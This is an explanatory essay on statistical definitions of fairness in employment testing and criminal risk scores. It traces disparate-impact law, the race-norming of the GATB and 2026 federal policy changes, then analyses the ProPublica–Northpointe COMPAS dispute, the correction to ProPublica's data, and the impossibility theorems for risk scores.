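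In 1978, four federal agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which set out how they would measure disparate impact. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer who hires 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants has a ratio of 50%, which is below that threshold. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and the agencies may excuse a larger one if it is based on only a few people or if special recruiting has made one group's applicants atypical.

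The four-fifths rule is a loose form of equal selection rates, but it can require more than Thorndike or Cole did. In Cole's Case B, the minority's selection rate is 19% of the majority's under individual parity, 62% under the constant ratio and 78% under equal opportunity, all below the 80% the rule requires. If two groups' test scores average one standard deviation apart, an employer who uses a single cutoff would have to hire about 96% of the higher-scoring group before the lower-scoring group's selection rate reached four fifths of the higher-scoring group's.

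A test that falls short can still be lawful if the employer validates it, for example by showing that scores correlate significantly with important elements of job performance. The employer may then keep using the test even if it selects the groups at very different rates, unless a substantially equally valid procedure would have less adverse impact. But validation is laborious. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 items that the Guidelines call essential for documenting a study of scores and performance. An employer whose hiring process as a whole had no adverse impact could usually avoid this work, because the agencies would not normally ask for validation of the individual parts. Employers therefore had a reason to keep their overall selection rates roughly equal across groups.

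### Ranking job seekers within their own group

The U.S. Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, advised the state offices that referred job seekers to employers. These offices had made little use of its decades-old General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). According to Linda Gottfredson of the University of Delaware, a critic of what the service did next, researchers had validated the test for only a few hundred of the thousands of jobs the offices filled. By 1980, new studies had persuaded the service that the test could predict performance in virtually all of these jobs. In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), Gottfredson explains that the service still feared employers would avoid the test because it had so much disparate impact. Black applicants averaged about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation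 below.

It therefore gave the offices separate conversion tables for Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else. Each table turned a raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group. For a family of skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became:

| Applicant's group | Percentile reported for a raw score of 300 |
|---|---|
| Black | 79 |
| Hispanic | 62 |
| All others, mainly white and Asian | 38 |

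The offices referred people in order of these percentiles. Three applicants with the same raw score could therefore rank far apart. A Black applicant whose raw score fell at the 50th percentile among white applicants typically had the same chance of referral as a white applicant at about the 84th. Gottfredson writes that the applicants never knew about the conversion and that few employers understood it even when told.

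Within-group scoring, which critics called race-norming, produces equal selection rates because the top 20% of each group have the same percentiles. The employment service still took the highest scorers in every group, unlike a quota filled without regard to scores. The service knew that a single ranking would yield a more productive workforce, but it reasoned that employers would balance their hiring by race in any case and would lose less productivity if they used the test to do it.

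When the Justice Department learned of the practice, it threatened to sue the employment service for discrimination against white applicants. William Bradford Reynolds, the department's civil rights chief, considered within-group scoring intentional racial discrimination that violated Title VII and the Constitution. In 1986 the two sides agreed that the service would stop extending the system until a committee of the National Academies had studied it. In its 1988 interim report, the committee called within-group referral "an effective way to balance the conflicting goals of productivity and racial equity" for an individual employer. The committee withheld its endorsement because it doubted the practice's legal status, was unsure whether the norm groups were representative, and worried that employers would misunderstand the scores.

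### Who bears the errors of an imperfect test

The committee's final report, *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), accepted that the GATB was unbiased in Cleary's sense. If anything, the test slightly overpredicted the performance of Black workers. But because it predicted performance only modestly, it led to "selection errors that weigh more heavily on minority workers than on majority workers". The committee considered this a scientific reason to raise minority scores until capable people from either group were about equally likely to be referred to an employer. This was effectively Cole's equal opportunity criterion, although Gottfredson complains that the committee ignored the literature on rival models of fairness.

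The committee illustrated the argument with the 136 carpenters whose supervisors had rated their work. Divided by race, the results were:

| | Good workers who passed | Good workers who failed | Poor workers who passed | Poor workers who failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (91) | 60 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Black (45) | 8 | 8 | 5 | 24 |

Among good workers, 85% of white carpenters passed the test but only 50% of Black carpenters did. Among poor performers, 45% of white carpenters and 17% of Black carpenters passed. The test's errors therefore favored white carpenters in both directions. The sample included only 16 good Black carpenters, so the exact percentages mean little, but one would expect differences in this direction when a test predicts weakly and the groups' averages differ.

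The same table supports the opposite complaint, that the test favored Black carpenters. Among those who passed, 87% of white carpenters were good workers, compared with 62% of Black carpenters. The committee looked at how likely capable workers were to pass, while an employer hiring everyone who passed would be more likely to look at what share of them were good workers.

Thorndike's criterion would change the result only a little. The number of white carpenters who passed was 97% of the number who were good workers, and for Black carpenters it was 81%, so two or three more Black passes would equalize the ratios. Equal opportunity requires many more. In Gottfredson's simulation of it, 31 Black carpenters pass instead of 13, and 17 of the 31 are poor workers, because the test is too weak to pick out six more good workers without also passing 12 more poor ones. Equal selection rates would require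 about 34 Black passes, so for these carpenters the committee's standard is close to a quota.

#### How large an adjustment?

The committee had a formula for its adjustment, and a short derivation explains why it is so large. Suppose two groups share a regression line, with scores and performance both measured in standard deviations, and their average scores differ by m. If r is the correlation between scores and performance, average performance differs by r × m. Now take a worker from each group who perform equally well, and estimate their scores from their performance. The expected gap between the two scores is

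m − r × (r × m) = m(1 − r²).

Adding this amount to the lower group's scores gives equally good workers from the two groups the same average score. The table below compares the standards for a gap of one standard deviation and a correlation of .30. The row for the constant ratio uses Darlington's version, in which group membership correlates equally with scores and performance.

| Standard | Added to the lower group's scores | Gap that remains |
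|---|---|---|
| Individual parity | 0 | 1.00 |
| Constant ratio | .70 | .30 |
| The committee's adjustment | .91 | .09 |
| Within-group scoring | 1.00 | 0 |

The committee found its own adjustment and within-group scoring "virtually identical" in most circumstances, and slightly preferred within-group scoring because it was simpler. The two methods diverge as prediction improves. A test that predicted perfectly would need no adjustment under the committee's standard, but within-group scoring would still erase the whole score gap between groups.

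Critics charged that the committee had understated the test's accuracy and so exaggerated the adjustment. They had technical reasons, including the committee's decision not to correct for the narrow range of scores among people already hired. But a higher estimate of accuracy would not have changed the result much, since the formula would remove 75% of the gap even if the correlation were .50.

#### The critics' other objections

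Gottfredson argued that the adjustment did not match the harm it was meant to correct. The test's errors hurt low scorers of every race, but the committee would have raised the scores of only Black and Hispanic applicants, and of all of them. If applicants were selected from the highest score down, most of the benefit would go to the higher-scoring members of those groups rather than to the capable low scorers whom the test had wrongly rejected. The adjustment for Black applicants would also be about twice as large as the one for Hispanic applicants.

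The adjustment does not identify the people whom the test misjudged, which counts against describing it as a correction of errors. This is a weaker objection to Cole's criterion, which requires that capable people have the same chance of selection in each group but does not require identifying them. A capable white applicant with a low score could still ask why belonging to a group with a high average should weaken their claim.

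Gottfredson also objected that the committee treated everyone above the pass point as equally able, even though good white workers tended to outperform good Black workers. Critics also thought the committee had presented a political preference as a scientific finding, and they were largely right that it wasn't scientific. Statistics can show that capable Black carpenters fail the test more often than capable white carpenters, but whether an employer owes them an equal chance even if more hires then fail is a question of values, as the psychometricians had recognized in 1976. The critics' preference for the highest predicted performance also depends on a value judgment.

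### The 1991 ban

According to Gottfredson, many employers privately welcomed the committee's report, and staff at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) used its reasoning to threaten several large companies with lawsuits unless they adjusted their scores. The committee's definition of fairness also entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. When this became public, the sponsors of the next bill, who were already denying that it required quotas, agreed to a ban on adjustment. Both parties supported the ban, and almost no one opposed it.

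The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Labor Department had already proposed to suspend the GATB for two years while it looked for ways to improve the test. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported in 1993 that anyone still using the test without adjusting scores had no clear guidance on whether the government would accept it as valid for a broad range of jobs.

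The ban rules out the most direct way to satisfy the constant ratio, equal opportunity or equal selection rates. It also rules out some forms of individual parity. In Cole's Case A, individual parity required a lower cutoff for minority applicants, which an employer may not use, however accurate the predictions behind it. The Act comes closest to Hunter and Schmidt's qualified individualism, which excludes race even where using it would improve the prediction.

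The same Act wrote disparate impact into Title VII. Employers therefore remained responsible for unequal selection rates unless they could justify the practice, but they could no longer adjust scores by group, the simplest way to equalize those rates. They could still look for a different test, give more weight to other qualifications, or use a pass mark instead of a ranking.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

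New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an examination for promotion, and white firefighters did better than the others. The city discarded the results because it risked a disparate-impact suit if it used them. Firefighters who had expected promotion then sued.

In 2009 the Supreme Court held that the city had violated the ban on disparate treatment. An employer may not take race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability without a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable, and the city had none. A gap in pass rates was not enough, and the city also needed strong evidence that the examination was not job-related or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The majority left employers free to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

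Timing matters because a firefighter who has studied for and passed an examination has a claim that no one has before the examination exists. But an employer who redesigns a test to narrow a racial gap is still acting with race in mind. Justice Antonin Scalia, in an opinion that no other justice joined, wrote that disparate-impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales". He predicted that the Court would eventually have to decide whether that law was compatible with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, a question the majority did not decide.

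### The law in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, the law on federally funded programs, to remove liability for unintentional disparate effects.

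On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel, which wrote the opinion at the request of the EEOC's chair, argued that the guidelines push employers into decisions based on race, as in New Haven. The office would keep disparate impact only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school graduation requirements would count as job-related unless they had no plausible connection with the job. A plaintiff would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and that an alternative with less disparate impact would work just as well for the employer.

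The Court in *Griggs* struck down an aptitude test and a high school requirement, so it is hard to see how the plaintiffs could have won under a presumption in the employer's favor. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given the company's history. But the Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent and ruled against it on other grounds. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former federal employment officials also object that the Office's opinion relies heavily on Scalia's solo concurrence and disregards how the *Ricci* majority reconciled the two parts of the statute.

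The opinion weakens validation, a safeguard that both individual parity and group parity need, even though it might seem to favor individual parity over group parity. An employer can treat applicants with equal prospects equally only if its test predicts success, and validation shows whether it does. Under the opinion, a plausible connection is enough, so an employer could rely on a useless test and turn away people whose prospects are as good as those of the people it hires.

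Federal agencies have acted on the opinion:

- The EEOC rescinded its affirmative action guidelines, which had allowed employers to consider race in response to an actual or likely adverse impact. Its enforcement plan now gives priority to disparate treatment, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*.
- The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations on July 31. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* adds that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.
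- In October the EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records. As Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reports, the guidance dated from 2012 and advised employers on screening applicants with criminal histories.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, including the validation framework. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The EEOC says its action would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

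The statute remains in force. The opinion is neither a court ruling nor an act of Congress, and it binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and state laws, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employer in late 2026 therefore faces much less risk of federal enforcement, but private plaintiffs can still sue over a gap in selection rates.

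### Hiring algorithms

The Uniform Guidelines cover any procedure an employer uses as a basis for employment decisions, a scope broad enough to include software that ranks résumés or scores recorded interviews. The EEOC had made such technology an enforcement priority. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) observes that the executive order makes it difficult for the agency to pursue unintentional discrimination caused by such a tool. This leaves a large gap in enforcement, because a program trained on past hiring decisions can produce unequal selection rates without anyone intending it.

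A company that finds such a gap in its software has few legally safe ways to close it. Using a separate cutoff for each group would repeat what the employment service did in the 1980s, and the 1991 Act forbids it where the software's score counts as an employment test. If a developer has two models that predict job performance equally well, the Guidelines recommend choosing the one with the smaller racial gap, and an employer who refuses it may lose a disparate-impact case under Title VII. But the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral step to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, so on its view an employer who chose that model because of its effect on race could also be breaking the law.

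Employers may also end up with less information about such gaps. In 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the reports in which employers give the race and sex of their workers. According to Seyfarth Shaw, Commissioner Kotagal objected that employers and investigators need workforce data for disparate-impact analysis and validation studies. Some states may still require reports. Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* describes a Colorado law that will do so even if the federal requirement ends. Without records of race, an employer cannot compare selection rates across racial groups or check whether its software predicts equally well for each group.

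## The COMPAS dispute

Florida's open-records laws allowed journalists to run this kind of check on COMPAS, a risk score that courts use. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the nonprofit news organization ProPublica, concluded that the score was "biased against blacks". Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the score was fair to both races, and three criminal justice researchers also found no racial bias. They all used records of the same defendants and, like the psychometricians of the 1970s, disagreed mainly about which rates to compare.

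### What COMPAS is and who uses it

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to the encyclopedia article *COMPAS (software)*, Northpointe created it in 1998 for planning rehabilitation, and courts later began consulting it at sentencing. Northpointe merged with other companies in 2017 and is now called equivant. *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner et al., 2020) explains that such tools usually have two parts, one that estimates the likelihood of reoffending and one that assesses the need for services such as drug treatment. COMPAS collects 137 items of information, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of them concern needs and are not used in the risk score.

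The risk score runs from 1 to 10, and the software labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The score is a decile, so it ranks a defendant against a reference group instead of giving a probability. To learn how often people with a score of 7 reoffend, researchers have to track them over time.

Broward County used the COMPAS score mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012, which led to a legal challenge, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to use the score, but not as the sole basis for a sentence (San Marcos Record, *Risk by Code*, 2026). Courts still have no settled way to handle competing definitions of fairness. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework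 based on judicial scrutiny.

California's prisons have used COMPAS for at least a decade, but the state reported in 2025 that its agencies used no high-risk automated systems. In June 2026 it listed six, including COMPAS, according to Johnson's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*. The list does not cover courts, because the reporting law exempts the judicial branch. A bill that would have barred state employees from relying solely on an automated system, a limit much like Wisconsin's, failed in the legislature in May 2026.

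### ProPublica's study

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and estimated from a random sample that about 4% of the matches were wrong. It counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, the period specified in Northpointe's guide. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. An arrest is an imperfect measure of crime, which limits what the score can show. After dropping people with less than two years of information, ProPublica had 7,214 defendants.

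The journalists combined medium and high scores into one "higher risk" category, because Northpointe's guide said that supervision agencies paid more attention to both. The results for black and white defendants were:

| | Labeled low risk | Labeled higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
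| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later showed that the table contains too many reoffenders because of an error, but the error barely affects ProPublica's main finding that the score's mistakes tended to count against black defendants and in favor of white ones. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label, was 44.8% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a low-risk label, was 28.0% for black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants.

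COMPAS has a separate score for violent crime, which was much less accurate. Only 20% of the people labeled higher risk for violence went on to commit a violent offense. Its false positive rate was 38% for black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

Unlike an employer, ProPublica could fill in all four cells of the table for each group, because a higher-risk label does not by itself keep anyone in jail, and many people with that label were released and did not reoffend. The table is still not a perfect record of what would have happened without the score. If judges detain people with high scores for longer, the detention may change how likely they are to reoffend.

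### Northpointe's reply

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the finding of racial bias. Its main argument was predictive parity, meaning that black and white defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended at roughly the same rate. Among defendants with that label, 63% of black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of white defendants (505 of 854) reoffended.

Northpointe considered ProPublica's error rates irrelevant, with "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge who sees a defendant's label can use the 63% and 59% figures to decide how seriously to take it. A false positive rate describes only people who will not reoffend, and nobody knows who they are when the judge decides. Northpointe also called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores.

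Predictive parity is a good answer to the charge that the label is misleading. It does not answer the objection that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants got the higher-risk label almost twice as often as white defendants. Predictive parity was also less exact for the low-risk label. Among people with that label, 35% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 29% of white defendants.

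### A test from the psychometric tradition

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp supported Northpointe's conclusion and feared that ProPublica's article would turn officials against risk scores in general. They cited decades of research in which such scores predicted better than professional judgment alone, and hoped scores could help reduce the prison population. They were not defending COMPAS in particular and did not endorse using risk scores at sentencing.

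They complained that ProPublica had ignored the professional standards for educational and psychological tests. Under those standards, the usual check for bias is close to Cleary's comparison of people with the same score. Flores and colleagues applied it to 5,278 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. The share who reoffended at each risk level was:

| Risk level | White defendants | Black defendants |
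|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

They then fitted regressions to the full ten-point score. Among people of the same age and sex, the odds of reoffending were 1.45 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Among people who also had the same score, the odds were only 1.09 times as high, a difference that was not statistically significant. The slope relating score to reoffending was almost identical for the two groups. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70% of the time for black defendants and 69% for white defendants.

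Flores and colleagues cited the 2010 paper by Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce for this method, though its main point was that the method often fails to detect differences in slope. This matters less here because the estimated slopes barely differed. The six-point gap in the low band is too large to be chance, but it does not show that a particular score means something different for each race. White defendants' scores clustered near the bottom of the scale, while black defendants' scores were spread evenly, so black defendants in the low band probably had higher average scores than white defendants in the same band.

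At each score level, black defendants reoffended slightly more often than white defendants. By Cleary's definition, any racial bias in the score therefore slightly favored black defendants, the opposite of what ProPublica concluded.

The same regressions contain strong evidence of bias against women, although Flores and colleagues were testing only for racial bias. At the same score and age, a woman's odds of reoffending were about 40% lower than a man's. ProPublica had also noticed this, estimating that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a version of the test designed for women, but Broward County did not use it. Individual parity seems to require that version, or at least a higher cutoff for women. But a county that used the women's version would treat men and women who gave the same answers differently because of their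 sex, which Hunter and Schmidt's qualified individualist would forbid.

Flores and colleagues also criticized ProPublica's study design. They said Northpointe had developed the general risk score for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. If so, Broward County had a reason to stop using it before trial, but the errors there still occurred. They also objected to reducing three risk levels to two, and recommended trying both possible splits. When they did, they found the racial gap each time. With medium and high combined, the false positive rates were 42% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When only high scores counted, the rates fell to 14% and 5%, but the ratio between them grew.

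### ProPublica's answer

ProPublica stood by its findings. It accepted that the score was about equally predictive for both races, but argued that this was fairness from the point of view of the judges using it. The statistician Andrew Gelman made the same distinction, telling ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective, "but from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased".

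ProPublica then compared the share of each group labeled higher risk with the share that reoffended. The software had labeled 59% of black defendants higher risk, although only 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, although 39% reoffended. ProPublica concluded that there were "too many people" in the higher-risk group for black defendants and too few for white ones. This is Thorndike's argument, applied to the people who get the bad outcome. The comparison between the races is informative, but "too many" depends on which scores count as higher risk. If only high scores counted, the software would have flagged 27% of the black defendants and 11% of the white defendants in the sample that Flores and colleagues used, far fewer than reoffended in either group.

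In its answer, ProPublica also mistakenly wrote that 45% of black defendants with a higher-risk label were misclassified, compared with 23% of white defendants. Those are percentages of the defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants with a higher-risk label, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the comparison ProPublica described supports Northpointe's position.

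ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a related mistake. It claims that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with a higher score, but the table shows reoffending rates of 59% for these white defendants and 63% for these black defendants. The claim comes from the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a label changes the odds. A higher-risk label multiplied the odds of reoffending by 2.23 for white defendants and by 1.61 for black defendants. But black defendants had higher odds before the label, at about 1.06 to 1 compared with .65 to 1, and their odds were still higher after it.

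Northpointe and ProPublica also argued over ProPublica's regression, which used race, age, sex, prior crimes, the current charge and later reoffending to predict who received a higher-risk label. ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to receive one. For a man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offenses and does not reoffend, the model gives about an 18% chance of a higher-risk label if he is white and 26% if he is black. Northpointe called the regression misspecified, and Flores and colleagues found it odd to predict a score from reoffending that happened after it.

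Checking Darlington's third definition of fairness, which compares the scores of people who perform equally well, requires a regression in this order. Flores and colleagues had tested Darlington's first definition, which is Cleary's. Both results can be correct, because a test can meet one definition and fail the other, as in Cole's Case B.

### The dispute in 1970s terms

To apply the 1970s criteria to COMPAS, we have to decide what counts as selection and what counts as success. Defendants want release, so we can treat release as selection. Suppose a low-risk label brings release and success means not reoffending for two years. This simplifies what happens in court, because judges also have other information. Barenstein notes that it is unclear how much the score influences bail, although a study of the same data found some effect at the boundaries between risk levels.

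| Criterion | What it compares | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share labeled low risk | 41% | 65% |
| Constant ratio | Share labeled low risk, divided by share who did not reoffend | .85 | 1.08 |
| Equal opportunity | Share labeled low risk among those who did not reoffend | 55% | 77% |
| Equal success among those selected | Share who did not reoffend among those labeled low risk | 65% | 71% |

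The score failed all four criteria. By the first three, it was too harsh on black defendants. It was too lenient by the fourth, because black defendants labeled low-risk reoffended more often than white defendants with the same label. To equalize those rates, the county would have had to give low-risk labels to fewer black defendants or more white ones.

ProPublica's central complaint was that COMPAS violated Cole's equal opportunity criterion. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who are not labeled low risk, so if it is equal across races, people who would not reoffend have the same chance of release whatever their race. Equal false negative rates correspond to the converse of Cole's criterion, under which people who would reoffend should have the same chance of detention. COMPAS labeled 72% of black reoffenders higher risk, compared with 52% of white reoffenders.

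ProPublica objected mainly to the labeling of 805 black defendants as higher risk who did not go on to reoffend. If black non-reoffenders had received low-risk labels as often as white ones, 384 of those 805 would have been labeled low risk. ProPublica was not mainly asking for equal selection rates, which would have required the county to label 888 more black defendants low risk. When Northpointe said that one should expect more black defendants to be labeled higher risk because they reoffended more often, ProPublica replied, "That is true, but not the whole story." Flores and colleagues accused ProPublica of treating a difference in average scores as bias, but that objection does not apply to false positive rates, which are calculated only among defendants who did not reoffend.

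Predictive parity, which Northpointe relied on, is a form of group parity rather than individual parity because it compares averages over everyone with the same label. If release is the good being allocated, the 63% and 59% are the failure rates of rejected applicants, so Northpointe was relying on the converse of Linn's criterion. Flores and colleagues came closer to individual parity because they compared people with the same score. If a score means the same for everyone, a county that applies one cutoff to it satisfies individual parity.

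Cole's argument fits criminal courts well in some ways. Courts are public institutions, which she thought owed capable people the most, and a defendant who would not reoffend has more at stake than a student who would have passed. There is also no fixed number of releases, so labeling one more black defendant low risk does not take a place from anyone else. But releasing someone who reoffends may harm a victim, while admitting a student who fails mainly hurts the student and the college. Anyone setting a policy to equalize error rates has to take the harm to victims into account.

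Both sides were right about the figures they chose, and researchers soon proved that even a better score usually could not have satisfied both.

### The error in the data

ProPublica released its data, which became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Three years later, Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission working independently of the agency, pointed out that the two-year file was wrong.

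ProPublica's court records ended around April 1, 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after April 1, 2014, for two full years. It correctly dropped people scored after that date who had not reoffended, but it kept those who had. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
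|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Reoffended, of those labeled higher risk | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Reoffended, of those labeled low risk | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |
| Thorndike's ratio | .85 | .76 | 1.08 | .98 |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rates do not change because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, none of whom were affected. The false negative rates hardly change because the extra reoffenders had received higher-risk labels about as often as the other reoffenders (62% compared with 63%).

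The correction weakens Northpointe's figures more. Slightly fewer than half of the white defendants labeled higher-risk reoffended, and the gap between the races on predictive parity grows from four percentage points to six. Chance could plausibly explain the original gap, but probably not the corrected one. The gap still favors black defendants, since those labeled higher-risk were more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same label.

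The correction also undermines part of ProPublica's answer to Northpointe, which said that the software underestimated how many white defendants would reoffend. In the corrected data, the software labeled 32% of white defendants higher risk and 30% reoffended, so there was no underestimate. The software overestimated reoffending among black defendants by more than before, labeling 57% higher risk while 43% reoffended. Thorndike's ratio still favors white defendants by about as much as before.

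Northpointe had reanalyzed the same file without noticing the error, and so had Flores and colleagues. Barenstein thought the error might have limited practical importance, since Northpointe was unlikely to have made the same mistake when it built the score. But researchers who test new fairness methods on ProPublica's two-year file will use the wrong reoffending rate unless they remove the 998 people wrongly included in it.

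## The impossibility theorems for risk scores

In the autumn of 2016, several researchers independently proved that no realistic score could have met both ProPublica's and Northpointe's fairness criteria, because black and white defendants in Broward County reoffended at different rates. The simplest proof uses only arithmetic.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the false positive rate, which was ProPublica's main evidence, to predictive parity, which was Northpointe's main defense. Take the two-by-two table for one group. Let R be the number of people who reoffend and N the number who do not. Let TP be the number of reoffenders with a higher-risk label and FP the number of non-reoffenders with that label. The false positive rate is FP/N, which equals a product of three ratios because R and TP cancel:

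FP/N = (R/N) × (FP/TP) × (TP/R).

Each ratio on the right has a familiar meaning:

- R/N is the group's odds of reoffending, or p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate.
- FP/TP is the number of wrong higher-risk labels for each correct one. If PPV is the share of people with that label who reoffend, this ratio is (1 − PPV)/PPV.
- TP/R is the share of reoffenders whom the label catches, or 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate.

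Substituting these gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

For the black defendants in ProPublica's table, R is 1,901, N is 1,795, TP is 1,369 and FP is 805. The three ratios are 1.059, .588 and .720. Their product is .448, the false positive rate ProPublica published.

If PPV and FNR are the same for both races, the last two factors are equal, so the ratio of the false positive rates must equal the ratio of the odds of reoffending. Those odds were 1.059 for black defendants and .649 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63. The table below sets two of the three figures for white defendants equal to those for black defendants and solves for the third.

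| Figures made equal | What happens to the third |
|---|---|
| PPV (63%) and false negative rate (28%) | The false positive rate is 45% for black defendants and 27% for white defendants |
| False positive rate (45%) and false negative rate (28%) | PPV is 63% for black defendants and 51% for white defendants |
| PPV (63%) and false positive rate (45%) | The label would have to catch 117% of white reoffenders, which is impossible |

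Chouldechova calls the gaps in error rates a "direct consequence" of combining predictive parity with different base rates. That combination guarantees a gap but does not determine its size. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, which is the product of three factors, 1.63 × 0.85 × 1.38. The first comes from the difference in base rates. The second narrowed the gap, because the high-risk label was correct slightly more often for black defendants. The third widened it, because 72% of black reoffenders were labeled high risk, compared with 52% of white reoffenders. Different cutoffs would have changed the last two factors. Correcting ProPublica's data does not remove the problem, because the base rates implied by Barenstein's correction, 43% and 30%, are slightly further apart than the original rates when expressed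 as odds.

The identity allows an exception when base rates are equal, and another when everyone the label flags reoffends. In the second case, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the label can miss the same share of reoffenders in each.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity applies to a label, so it depends on a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a theorem about the score itself. They considered scores that state a probability, and three conditions that such a score might meet:

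- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who score 30%, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions express ProPublica's complaint without using a cutoff. According to the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have the same base rate or the outcome can be predicted perfectly.

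The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who do not. If both balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in each group. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its base rate p, because at every score the expected number of reoffenders is the number of people times the score. The group's average is also a mixture of x and y, so

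p·y + (1 − p)·x = p.

Rearranging gives (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y). If y is less than 1, then

p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

The right side is the same for both groups, so their odds of reoffending, and therefore their base rates, must be equal. If y equals 1, every reoffender has a score of 100% and x must be zero, which is perfect prediction.

Suppose a calibrated score gave non-reoffenders of both races in Broward County an average predicted risk of 35%. Black reoffenders would then have to average 67% and white reoffenders 46%.

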